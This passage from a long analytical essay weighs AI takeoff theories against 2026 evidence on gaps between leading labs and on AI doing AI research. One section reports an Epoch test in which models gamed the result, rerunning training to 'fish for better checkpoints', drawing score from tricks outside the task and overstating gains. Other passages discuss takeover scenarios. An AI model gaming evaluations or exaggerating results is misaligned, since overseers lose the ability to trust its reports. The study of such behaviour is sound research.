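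This may be too pessimistic about the followers. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within 3.5 points of GPT-5, then four months old, with about a sixteenth of the estimated training computation. But labs also use computation for research and for serving customers. Epoch calls the total a lab's compute budget, and data on it are scarce.

American export controls on advanced chips add to the difficulty for Chinese labs. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Some chips still reach China despite the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia, and Chinese companies have also rented computers abroad. Still, Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap with American AI may be widening. Epoch thought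 in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years.

Labs can also make their models harder to copy by restricting who uses them. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before releasing it to the public. A lab could limit its strongest model to a few trusted customers for much longer, which would leave competitors with no outputs to train on. Copying has limits even when competitors have access. The smallest model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 29% on a mathematics competition on which R1 scored 80%. Strong reasoning also seems to need a lot of trial and error by the model itself, so a lab that relies on copying must still build the equipment for that.

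### What the scores leave out

Public tests usually cover only models that a lab has released. OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic waited 114 days between finishing Mythos and releasing Fable in 2026, assuming it finished Mythos in mid-February. That wait is as long as many of the lags in the table above. Chinese labs probably test their models for less time before release, which would make them appear closer to the American labs than they are.

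Delays can also make a lab look further behind than it is, as Google's apparent slump in 2026 shows. The measured gap changes a lot from month to month because OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 213 days in the GPT-4 era.

Tests also become less useful for comparing labs as models improve, because once the best models all score near the maximum, they look equal even if they aren't. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Google's apparent lag therefore depends heavily on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index in November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, about two points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. But on GDPx, which Kan and colleagues designed to be so hard that no model scored above 12%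 at its launch, GPT-6.2 Astra completed nearly twice as many tasks as Carbon.

Some tasks in GDPx, a hard test, involve hacking or biology. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models sometimes refuse these tasks for safety reasons, which lowers their scores. Kan and colleagues suspect these refusals are why another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, came first in biology.

The way a test is run can affect scores more than which lab built the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% in the standard setup but 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). Two labs with equally capable models could therefore look far apart if one model was tested in an adapted setup and the other in the standard one.

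An overall score also hides uneven strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an early set of results in which Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall. Astra had set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable led in software by 167 to 164. Indexes that weight such skills differently can disagree about which model is ahead. In September, the Artificial Analysis index had Fable 5.1 five points ahead of Astra, but Epoch later calculated a 99% probability that Astra was more capable. With this much disagreement, it makes more sense to ask how far ahead each lab was at a particular job than which lab was two months ahead in general.

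AI research is the work that matters most for a takeoff, but few public tests measure it well. Performance at ordinary work is a partial substitute. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were roughly level, while open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. In cybersecurity, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found a gap. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones.

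### The firms that dropped out

Another problem with saying that the leading labs are close together is that a lab that falls far behind no longer counts as leading. Suppose the progress of ten labs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. On average, the first and third labs will be about five months apart, but the first and last will be more than eighteen months apart. Anyone who looks only at the top three will see a close race, however far behind the other labs are.

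Many companies have dropped out. Huawei and AI21 both built models as large as GPT-3 in 2021, but neither has a model among today's leaders. Inflection, an American start-up that aimed to compete with GPT-4, effectively stopped competing in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. Mistral is still in business, but its models are far behind the best ones. The typical company that set out to build a frontier model has therefore fallen behind by much more than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

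The leading group has become small. Cloutier and colleagues call OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly, and the two companies took the first four places on GDPx. Google does better on the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index, and Meta is close on coding, so a count of three or four seems fairer. All four are American and can spend tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by August 2026, so it can fund its next model in a way that a new competitor can't.

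There is room for many more companies a few months behind the leaders. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), observed that many Chinese companies had roughly caught up with the best open-weight models in only about six months, and that some had started only after DeepSeek's success. A company can also sustain a business while a few months behind. Fireworks, which hosts models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume that OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March.

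## Whether AI-run research will widen the lead

Yudkowsky's most distinctive forecast was that a project whose AI does the work of improving AI would leave the others behind. The close race among the leading labs doesn't yet test this, because people still direct the labs' research. Labs have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, so we can now estimate how close they are to AI-run research and look for early signs of a widening lead.

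### How much of the research AI already does

OpenAI's researchers hand tasks to coding agents, AI programs that write code and run experiments over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the agents finished, without help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

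Researchers also changed what they delegated between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks suit an agent. The figures leave out work that nobody delegates. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI said that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. People had also stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

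Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose a recent training method in which a model learns from its own mistakes, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper on that method, to invent something as good. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 hours of GPU time, about sixteen days on a machine with eight chips. The models had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

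By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training and got part of its score from tricks outside the task. Correcting for both reduces the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but still fell short of the human method. This suggests these models have difficulty carrying out a good idea even when they have already learned it.

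The test covers only one method, and the comparison is harsh because Epoch AI chose a human success that was good enough to publish. Most human projects with the same budget would probably not have matched it either. Still, an AI that exaggerates its results can't run a self-improvement loop alone, because someone has to check every claimed improvement before building on it.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. But METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

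Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much less impressed by what happens inside the labs. An extrapolation from public tests suggests that by 1 September the best models could do tasks almost 27 hours long with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

METR and Naam could both be right. An agent that often fails can still speed up research if its failures are easy to spot and each researcher runs several agents at once, as most OpenAI researchers now do. The labs would then be in a period that Yudkowsky's theory allows for, in which AI helps people to improve AI but can't yet replace them.

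That period could end abruptly even if automation proceeds smoothly. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. If AI did 75% of research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 4 times faster. At 98% it would go 50 times faster, and at 99% it would go 100 times faster. A lab at 99% would therefore be twice as fast as a lab at 98%, although labs at 20% and 21% would be almost equally fast. The main reason to doubt that this would happen in practice is that experiments need chips, however many AI researchers are waiting for the results.

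### Who gets the speed-up

Whether faster research widens a lead depends on which labs speed up, and when. Suppose two labs are two months apart and AI can double the pace of research. The table shows where they stand a year after the leader speeds up.

| Who speeds up | Time the second lab needs to reach the leader's level | Gap in ability, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs on the same day, with similar tools | 1 month | 2 |
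| Each lab when its own AI reaches a certain ability | 2 months | 4 |
| Only the leader | 14 months | 14 |

AI-run research doesn't seem to have widened the lead so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index within days of Fable's release. If AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic alone, OpenAI should have found it harder to catch up so quickly. But OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so both labs may have sped up by similar amounts.

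The first two rows are much harder to tell apart. An observer would have to date each lab's progress to within a few weeks, and release dates are too unreliable for that.

The labs' own figures don't settle this, because they measure different things. OpenAI counts how often agents finish delegated tasks. Anthropic estimates the share of its research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. That estimate, based partly on Claude's own ratings, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Naam relies on data from OpenAI and Google, and discusses an objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of both. Nobody outside the labs can rule that out until the labs publish comparable figures. Comparing them may also become more difficult, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model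 capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

Safety measures can also change the lead. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. When it later restricted work on Astra for security reasons, its researchers' use of computing for experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. They offset about 85% of the drop by moving chips to other models. A pause on one model may therefore slow a lab less than its length suggests, but if rivals are only weeks behind, it could still let one of them reach the next step first.

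### What current models assume about the gap

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its own AI to speed up its research. OpenBrain's lead grows because it keeps its best research AI in-house, and shrinks when Chinese spies steal a copy of one of its models. The scenario thus combines Yudkowsky's loop inside one project with the kind of leak Hanson expected, though the leak requires a state intelligence operation. AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027, so a few months' lead matters a great deal.

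Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, have changed their forecasts several times since. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a leading lab would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) put AI milestones slightly sooner still.

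METR's report on Anthropic then led to a bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows things down. By this they mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

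Mowshowitz (2026) is less sure about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to the report. Christiano, however, now warns that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. He may still expect gradual progress, since many labs could go through a very fast takeoff together. A forecast of when AI will take over research is weak evidence of how many labs will have such an AI at the same time.

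In 2025, Forethought examined whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, with no increase in the number or quality of chips. The answer depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research doubles. This number plays the same role as the exponent in Shulman's model of brain emulations. If it is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If it is 0.8, each takes about 19% longer, so progress slows.

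A number above 1 favours the leader, because it can accelerate without waiting for a chip factory or sharing its gains with suppliers that also serve its rivals. The gap is most likely to shrink if AI researchers can't get far without more experiments, because the leader would then have to keep buying chips, and the advantage would pass to whichever labs could get the most of them. Leaks could also shrink the gap, since stolen software gives a rival most of what the leader has if both own similar hardware.

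*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), written for the American policy research organisation RAND, models competition between a leading and a following economy. It tracks the leader's advantage in technology, in the use of AI across its economy, and in hardware. Better technology leads to wider use, which produces lessons that improve the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. The follower catches up because technology spreads and because new capital takes time to put to work.

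A much simpler version shows why small differences matter. Suppose feedback adds 30% a year to the gap and copying removes 50%. The gap then shrinks by 20% a year and halves in about three years. If the figures are swapped, the gap grows by 20% a year and doubles in about four years. In that case, closing one point of the gap now would make it about 2.5 points smaller in five years, which fits Sytsma's finding that followers gain most by acting early.

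Sytsma also found that a lead can become permanent without an intelligence explosion, because income from AI can pay for hardware that the follower can't afford. One AI company could likewise pull ahead because it has more customers and money, even if AI never improves itself in the way Yudkowsky expected. Observers might then mistake its success for evidence of his theory. But Sytsma modeled whole economies and assumed that AI can fully replace human workers. Labs can also raise money from investors who think they will catch up, so a temporary shortage of revenue may hurt a lab less than it hurts a follower in the model.

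### A method that needs little research

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that people who focus on language models may be missing the most dangerous case. He argued in 2025 that language models will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will eventually discover a very different method that works more like the human brain. The main evidence for such a method is the brain. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet people have used their brains to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution prepared them for.

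Byrnes guesses that an AI of this kind could learn to think at human level on something like a single gaming graphics card. Going from the first clearly impressive version to superintelligence might take zero to thirty person-years of research and at most two calendar years. This step could be so short because the new AI would have to work everything out for itself, whereas language models get much of their ability by imitating human writing. Reaching human level would be the hard part, and an AI that could do it could probably keep improving, as AlphaZero did.

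This argument for a sharp takeoff doesn't need recursive self-improvement. Recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve, would be so low that ordinary researchers could make enormous progress in months. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on AI doing AI research, because by the time an AI can do that research well enough, the sudden jump will already have happened.

However, cheap computing could also produce many competitors instead of one winner. Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups could use it to build a superintelligence. A local takeoff therefore requires the first group either to keep the method secret or to finish very quickly, before it spreads. Byrnes considers a quick finish possible, and doesn't rule out reaching superintelligence in a single training run.

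Readers objected to several steps. One argued, much as Christiano had, that weaker versions of the new method would come first. Byrnes had already answered similar arguments by saying that something would have to hold the weaker versions back for a long time, and that he couldn't think of anything that would. Another reader doubted that the brain's method is simple enough for anyone to discover all at once. A third pointed out that several competing network designs perform about as well as the transformer but not much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that these designs may all share a weakness.

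Storing one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 3,000 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. This assumes that a program would need one number per connection, which Byrnes needn't accept, but it shows how much the hardware needed depends on the guess about efficiency.

One reader thought that if language models stall, there is little reason to expect a better method within ten years. Another replied that computing is now cheap enough for many more people to look for a better method. Performing about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. The second reader still thought that such reasons alone shouldn't raise the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25%.

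Evidence from 2026 counts against one part of Byrnes's view. Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a programming library or a search engine, but Codex contributed ideas to the training of a leading model. If language models can help find a better method, the labs that own the best ones may find it first. The new method could then widen the lead among the existing labs rather than come from an unknown team.

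### Leads that would favour each side

Hanson's and Christiano's theories imply that the second lab's lag should shrink in calendar time as AI does more of the research. If shared advances make every lab four times as fast, a two-month lag becomes two weeks. Their case would also be stronger if labs reported similar accelerations and quickly matched each other's improvements in AI research itself.

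Yudkowsky's theory would gain support if rivals stayed two months behind the leading lab while research became four times as fast, because those two months would then contain eight months of progress at the old pace. A lag that grew with each new model would be stronger evidence, especially if the leader had no more chips or money than its rivals. The evidence might be clearest if the leading lab stopped selling its best research model and still improved faster than everyone else.

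Byrnes thinks that lags between companies that all build language models are weak evidence about the future. A small team that used very little computing to do something no language model could do would be much better evidence. He also expects that language models will never found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help.

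## How strongly the narrow gaps count for or against each theory

None of the takeoff theorists described an industry in which a few very rich companies sell closely matched general-purpose models. The table compares the industry each theory implied with the actual industry in late 2026.

| Theory | Serious projects | Lead | Spillover | Money needed | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's local takeoff | Few with a real chance, probably small teams | Possibly only days before the threshold, enormous after it | Ordinary ideas spread, decisive ones don't | Modest | General |
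| Hanson's distributed progress | Many | Short | Strong | Not a main theme | Specialised |
| Brain emulation first | Dozens | Up to about a year | Strong after the first success | Under a billion dollars an attempt | Copies of particular people |
| Bostrom's race | A handful | Months to a few years | Partial | Anything from very little to a huge programme | General |
| Christiano's gradual takeoff | A few giants, perhaps some challengers | Short | Strong | Very large, rising for years | Left open |
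| Drexler's services | Many suppliers | Confined to particular services | Customers combine different firms' services | Left open | Specialised |
| The industry in late 2026 | Three or four leaders, with others some months behind | About a week to a few months among the leaders | Strong, despite secrecy | Tens of billions of dollars | General, with specialised products built on them |

Christiano's theory comes closest to what happened. But he wrote in 2018, after AlphaGo had shown what a rich lab could do, and he described a few giant firms in 2021, after GPT-3. Big budgets were much harder to foresee in 2008, when Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing, so either of them would have deserved more credit than Christiano for expecting such budgets.

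Bostrom was right about a handful of projects with short leads, but he also allowed for leads of up to a few years and projects of almost any size, a range so wide that he was unlikely to be wrong. Hanson expected the short leads and the spillover, but not the general systems. Yudkowsky expected general systems and thought they would need little money. In a 2022 comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Kokotajlo wrote that AGI no longer looked likely to be a collection of specialised modules from different subcontractors, like an F-35 fighter jet. This counts against Drexler's theory as well as Hanson's.

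The brain emulation scenario is hard to score at all, because the gaps between language-model companies are almost no evidence about a different technology.

Counting matches in the table is a poor way to rank the theories, because vague theories match easily and some of the features tend to occur together.

### What the gaps do to the odds

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one theory divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds of the first theory against the second before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

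In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Christiano mentioned a bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. However, Christiano had expected the result to be mostly noise, and the bet was about the speed of progress, not competition between labs. The two companies also made their announcements within days of each other, much as Christiano's theory of closely matched labs would suggest.

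Nobody before 2020 seems to have recorded a probability that labs would be closely matched, so the figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose close competition in the 2020s had a probability of 0.7 under distributed progress. Local takeoff needs two figures because it has two versions. In the strict basement version, a small team with modest hardware makes the decisive advance in secret, so close competition between famous, expensive labs might have a probability of 0.1. The threshold version predicts only that one project will pull away once AI can improve itself strongly. It implies little about how close competitors will be before then, so 0.5 seems reasonable.

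| Version of local takeoff | Illustrative probability of close labs | Odds for distributed progress, starting from even | Chance that distributed progress is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict basement | 0.1 | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| Threshold only | 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |

The evidence against the strict version is substantial, but its exact strength is very uncertain. If the probability of close labs under that version were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the odds would be only 3.5 to 1, and blog posts from 2008 are too imprecise to distinguish the two values. The result for the threshold version is less sensitive to the exact probability, because any value between 0.4 and 0.7 gives odds between 1.75 to 1 and even. The gaps should therefore hardly change anyone's mind about it.

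A reader may still have good reasons to reject the threshold version. In his 2022 essay *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano denied that an AI crosses a crucial threshold when it becomes smart enough to improve itself, because he expected this ability to grow gradually. He found Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds much less plausible than those about speed. Someone who agrees might start at 9 to 1 against the threshold version and move to about 13 to 1 after considering the narrow gaps between labs. Nearly all of their doubt would come from arguments about how AI improves.

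The narrow gaps also barely distinguish between the theories that predicted them. If Christiano's theory gave close labs a probability of 0.8, the gaps would favor it over Hanson's by a factor of only about 1.1. The race Bostrom described could easily have looked this close too. His main claim is about the lead divided by the length of the takeoff, and so far we have only a rough figure for the lead.

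### Who may choose the version

Yudkowsky's writing has passages that support both the strict basement version, which a critic will want to test, and the threshold version, which a defender will prefer. He told the basement story many times, but he also described a rival only seven days behind and allowed that programmers might push AI smoothly up to about human level.

It is probably fairest to weight the versions by how much he emphasized each at the time. If the strict version gets 70% of the weight and the threshold version 30%, the probability of close labs under local takeoff as a whole was 0.22, and the odds for distributed progress are about 3 to 1. With equal weights, they are 2.3 to 1. Other weights could be reasonable, but they should be based on the old texts, not on what would help either side now.

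The threshold version would have gained less support than the strict version if the labs had turned out to be far apart. On the same illustrative figures, wide gaps had a probability of 0.3 under distributed progress, 0.9 under the strict version and 0.5 under the threshold version. They would therefore have favoured the strict version over distributed progress by 3 to 1, but the threshold version by only 1.7 to 1. Anyone who would have counted a runaway lab in 2023 as evidence for local takeoff has to count the close race as evidence against it.

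Hanson's theory needs the same treatment, because "distributed progress" is also the most convenient version of what he expected. The whole outcome is that a few rich labs sell closely matched general models. This might have had a probability of 0.15 under Hanson's full picture with its specialised tools, 0.05 under the strict basement version, and 0.3 under a threshold version that expects general systems. With those probabilities, the outcome still favours Hanson's theory over the basement version by 3 to 1, but it now favours the threshold version over Hanson's by 2 to 1. Whether the present industry favours Hanson or Yudkowsky can therefore depend on whether the test includes the kind of system the labs sell.

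Steven Byrnes defends another version, in which a small team makes the decisive advance using a new method and very little computing. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he complains that most AI safety researchers regard this kind of scenario as somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He is right that close competition between language-model companies doesn't falsify his scenario. The gaps between those companies could be narrow or wide without affecting a team that uses a different method, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

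But Byrnes wrote in 2025, when the close race was already visible, so its compatibility with his version is not evidence for that version. The support has to come from his argument from the human brain. One reader also disputed the clean separation between the new method and the old industry. This reader expected developers to combine early, inefficient forms of the new method with language models, and to run them on huge clusters more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. If that is right, the existing labs would probably be among the first to benefit, and the gaps between them would matter again.

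### Looking only before a takeoff

All observations of the AI industry so far come from before a takeoff. Six years of close competition therefore aren't six separate tests of what happens at the takeoff threshold, just as seeing that water stays liquid at 60, 70 and 80 degrees doesn't test the claim that it boils at 100.

There is also a selection effect. The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's theory would be one lab quickly pulling far ahead of all the others and taking control, but if that had already happened, there might be nobody left to discuss it. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) describes the same problem for cosmic disasters. Even if they were very frequent, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had survived so far.

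Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of selection biases estimates of catastrophic risk based on the historical record. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it does not.

The disagreement makes a modest difference. Imagine 100 possible histories in which the strict basement version is true. On the illustrative figures, 10 have close labs and 90 have wide gaps. Suppose that by now a third of the wide-gap histories would have ended in a takeoff that left no observers. Close labs then occur in 10 of the 70 remaining histories, or about 14% instead of 10%. If distributed progress predicts no such takeoffs, comparing only the surviving histories reduces its advantage from 7:1 to about 5:1.

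However, leaving out the other 30 histories may be a mistake. Under the strict version, there was a 30% chance of a takeoff by now, so the fact that none has happened is some evidence against it. Counting that evidence brings the ratio back to 7 to 1. The selection effect could therefore change the ratio by a factor of about 1.4, while choosing between the strict version and the threshold version changes it by a factor of 5. The selection effect would be smaller if some takeoffs left people alive to report them.

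### Scoring the 2008 debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, is the most thorough attempt to score the old arguments. It covers what the two men wrote and said between 2008 and 2013.

| Yudkowsky's side of the question | 1a3orn's verdict | An objection from readers |
|---|---|---|
| AIs can't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson clearly better | Developers mostly retrain their systems |
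| One project's improvements do little for others | Hanson clearly better | Yudkowsky may have meant something narrower |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson clearly better | The right algorithms would have gone far on old hardware |
| A few big insights lead to powerful AI | Leaning towards Hanson | The GPT models rest on very few insights |
| The right architecture matters more than human knowledge | Too unclear to call | Systems that imitate people favour Hanson |
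| Ordinary AI comes before brain emulation | Yudkowsky better, by a small margin | – |
| The hand-coded database Cyc is a dead end | Yudkowsky clearly better | Hanson's error went deeper than Cyc |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson did a little better overall, but thought a reader could defend anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson. The result favors Hanson more strongly on industry structure, because his three clear wins all concern how easily rivals can keep up or how much money they need. Yudkowsky's clear win on Cyc concerns how to build an AI.

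In the argument about exchanging knowledge, 1a3orn pointed out that people can combine two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights. Readers replied in the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* that this works when both networks began as the same network and shared their early training. If two language models were trained separately and learned different facts, nobody can easily merge them into one model that has learned both. Another reader answered that hobbyists were already moving GPT-4's abilities into smaller models by training them on examples generated by GPT-4.

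Yudkowsky seems to have been partly right about the technical difficulty, but it has mattered less to competition than he expected, because companies can instead train their models on the answers of a rival's model.

Who was right about whether improvements spread between AI projects also depends on what Yudkowsky meant. 1a3orn reasoned that a better transformer would help with speech, images and text at many companies. One reader suspected that this missed the point, because Yudkowsky had written about an AI that changes its own code and then tries to sell the change to an AI with different code. No one has yet seen an AI do this at the level he had in mind. But he assumed that AI projects would have "completely incommensurable architectures", and the leading labs now use very similar ones, so Hanson was right about this premise, though nobody has tested the conclusion.

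In the dispute over computing power, one reader imagined sending researchers in 2008 either modern AI chips without any explanation or the paper that introduced the transformer without any chips. This reader thought the paper alone would have let them make a lot of progress, since they could have bought more hardware once they knew what to do with it. Another noted that a trained language model can run on a laptop, which fits Yudkowsky's view that thinking takes little computing power and that finding the right program is the hard part. Someone replied that laptop-sized models were much worse than the best ones, and that a laptop couldn't train them.

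The cost of training matters most for the number of competitors, because a company can't enter the race with a laptop if it needs a data centre to make the model. Yudkowsky later blamed the heavy use of computing on researchers' "cognitive limitations" rather than on any basic fact about computer science. He might be right, and a cheaper method might still make a basement project possible in the future. But his readers in 2008 would still have been badly surprised by training costs in the 2020s.

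Several readers wanted to wait. One thought it reasonable to postpone most of the verdicts because the debate was about a period that hasn't arrived, and Yudkowsky had always expected things to change a great deal by then. This is a strong reason not to declare a winner on takeoff, but a weaker reason to ignore the verdicts on sharing and computing, because both debaters used the AI of their own day as evidence on those questions.

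1a3orn also drew a lesson about method from Hanson's predictions doing better than Yudkowsky's. Hanson relied on economic ideas that had made successful predictions before, whereas Yudkowsky relied on new ideas about evolution and brains. The lesson may have some merit, but the sample is tiny. Hanson's economic reasoning also led him to expect specialised AI systems, a prediction 1a3orn didn't score separately.

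### Who claimed what about the record

In 2021, Yudkowsky wrote, "I claim that I came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate." Jotto999 criticised him for this in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, comparing him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession without giving a date and takes credit whenever the market falls.

Yudkowsky's best evidence was GPT-3. By his account, Hanson had expected developers to need separately trained systems for many specific fields. Yudkowsky remembered answering that the human brain has no special region for designing cars, and he said GPT-3 had turned out simpler and more general than even he had argued. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that 1a3orn searched the debate book for words such as "car" and "cortex" and couldn't find this argument. Yudkowsky's 2008 posts do argue for AI with broad abilities, so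 he deserves credit for expecting general systems, but less for expecting simple ones.

Christiano agreed with much of this. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, he wrote that Yudkowsky looked unusually good on how far AI would get and on general methods beating field-by-field engineering. He thought Yudkowsky's view seemed better than Hanson's across all their disagreements in 2008. But he didn't think Yudkowsky had clearly won the foom debate, over whether a small group could quickly take over the world.

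Christiano pointed out that AI projects had become billion-dollar projects that depended on huge computing contracts. He thought that nine people taking over the world with AI looked, if anything, "even more improbable and crazy" than it had in 2008. He saw the question now as whether a $10 trillion company could suddenly grow to $300 trillion, roughly the size of the world.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. He guessed that nine of them could have made 80% as much progress, and that teams of five to ten would continue to produce some of the best work. Christiano answered that fewer than ten people had built GPT-2, but that it was very far from taking over the world, and that projects grew as they came closer to that kind of power. Ten months later, another commenter, Zack M. Davis, counted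 about 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, although some had worked in areas such as law and product management. Habryka called this counterevidence and said he was now less confident in his view.

Habryka's better point about the $300 trillion was that an AI could kill most people with a cheap biological weapon without first outgrowing the world economy. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's own story was about growth. In it, an AI becomes so much better at research than everyone else that it soon builds more than the rest of the world combined. Christiano thought something like this could still happen, but over years and with much of the money going to the suppliers of computing.

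Christiano's figures also give some support to the idea of a single winner. A project worth $10 million would have to double about 25 times to reach $300 trillion, while a company worth $10 trillion would have to double only five times. High costs make a basement team much less likely to win, but they also mean that the leader will start much closer in value to the whole world.

Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about what AI tools would do for their makers. Habryka imagined a small team using such tools to overtake much larger companies. Christiano thought a team made three times as productive by Codex would be closer to Hanson's story than to Yudkowsky's, especially since everyone was selling such tools instead of keeping them for private use. His point about selling fairly described the industry in 2022.

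A month later, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano listed two of Yudkowsky's predictions about how science works. One, which Christiano called incorrect, was that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson. The other was that real AI would probably come from a small team rather than a big industry.

Readers have disagreed about whether Christiano meant that the second prediction had failed too. Byrnes originally described it as a failed prediction in *Foom & Doom 1*. A reader objected that "incorrectly" in Christiano's sentence applies only to the Higgs boson. Byrnes agreed that his summary wasn't good and changed it to say that Christiano cites the prediction "as evidence against Eliezer's judgment and expertise". He remained confident that Christiano had wanted readers to take it that way.

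The grammar supports the objector. So does Christiano's comment the month before that the prediction "isn't yet settled", though it was clear "which way the wind blows". That is also the most accurate description of the evidence now. Large companies have built every leading model since, but none of those models is the AI that Yudkowsky was talking about.

### One cause behind several observations

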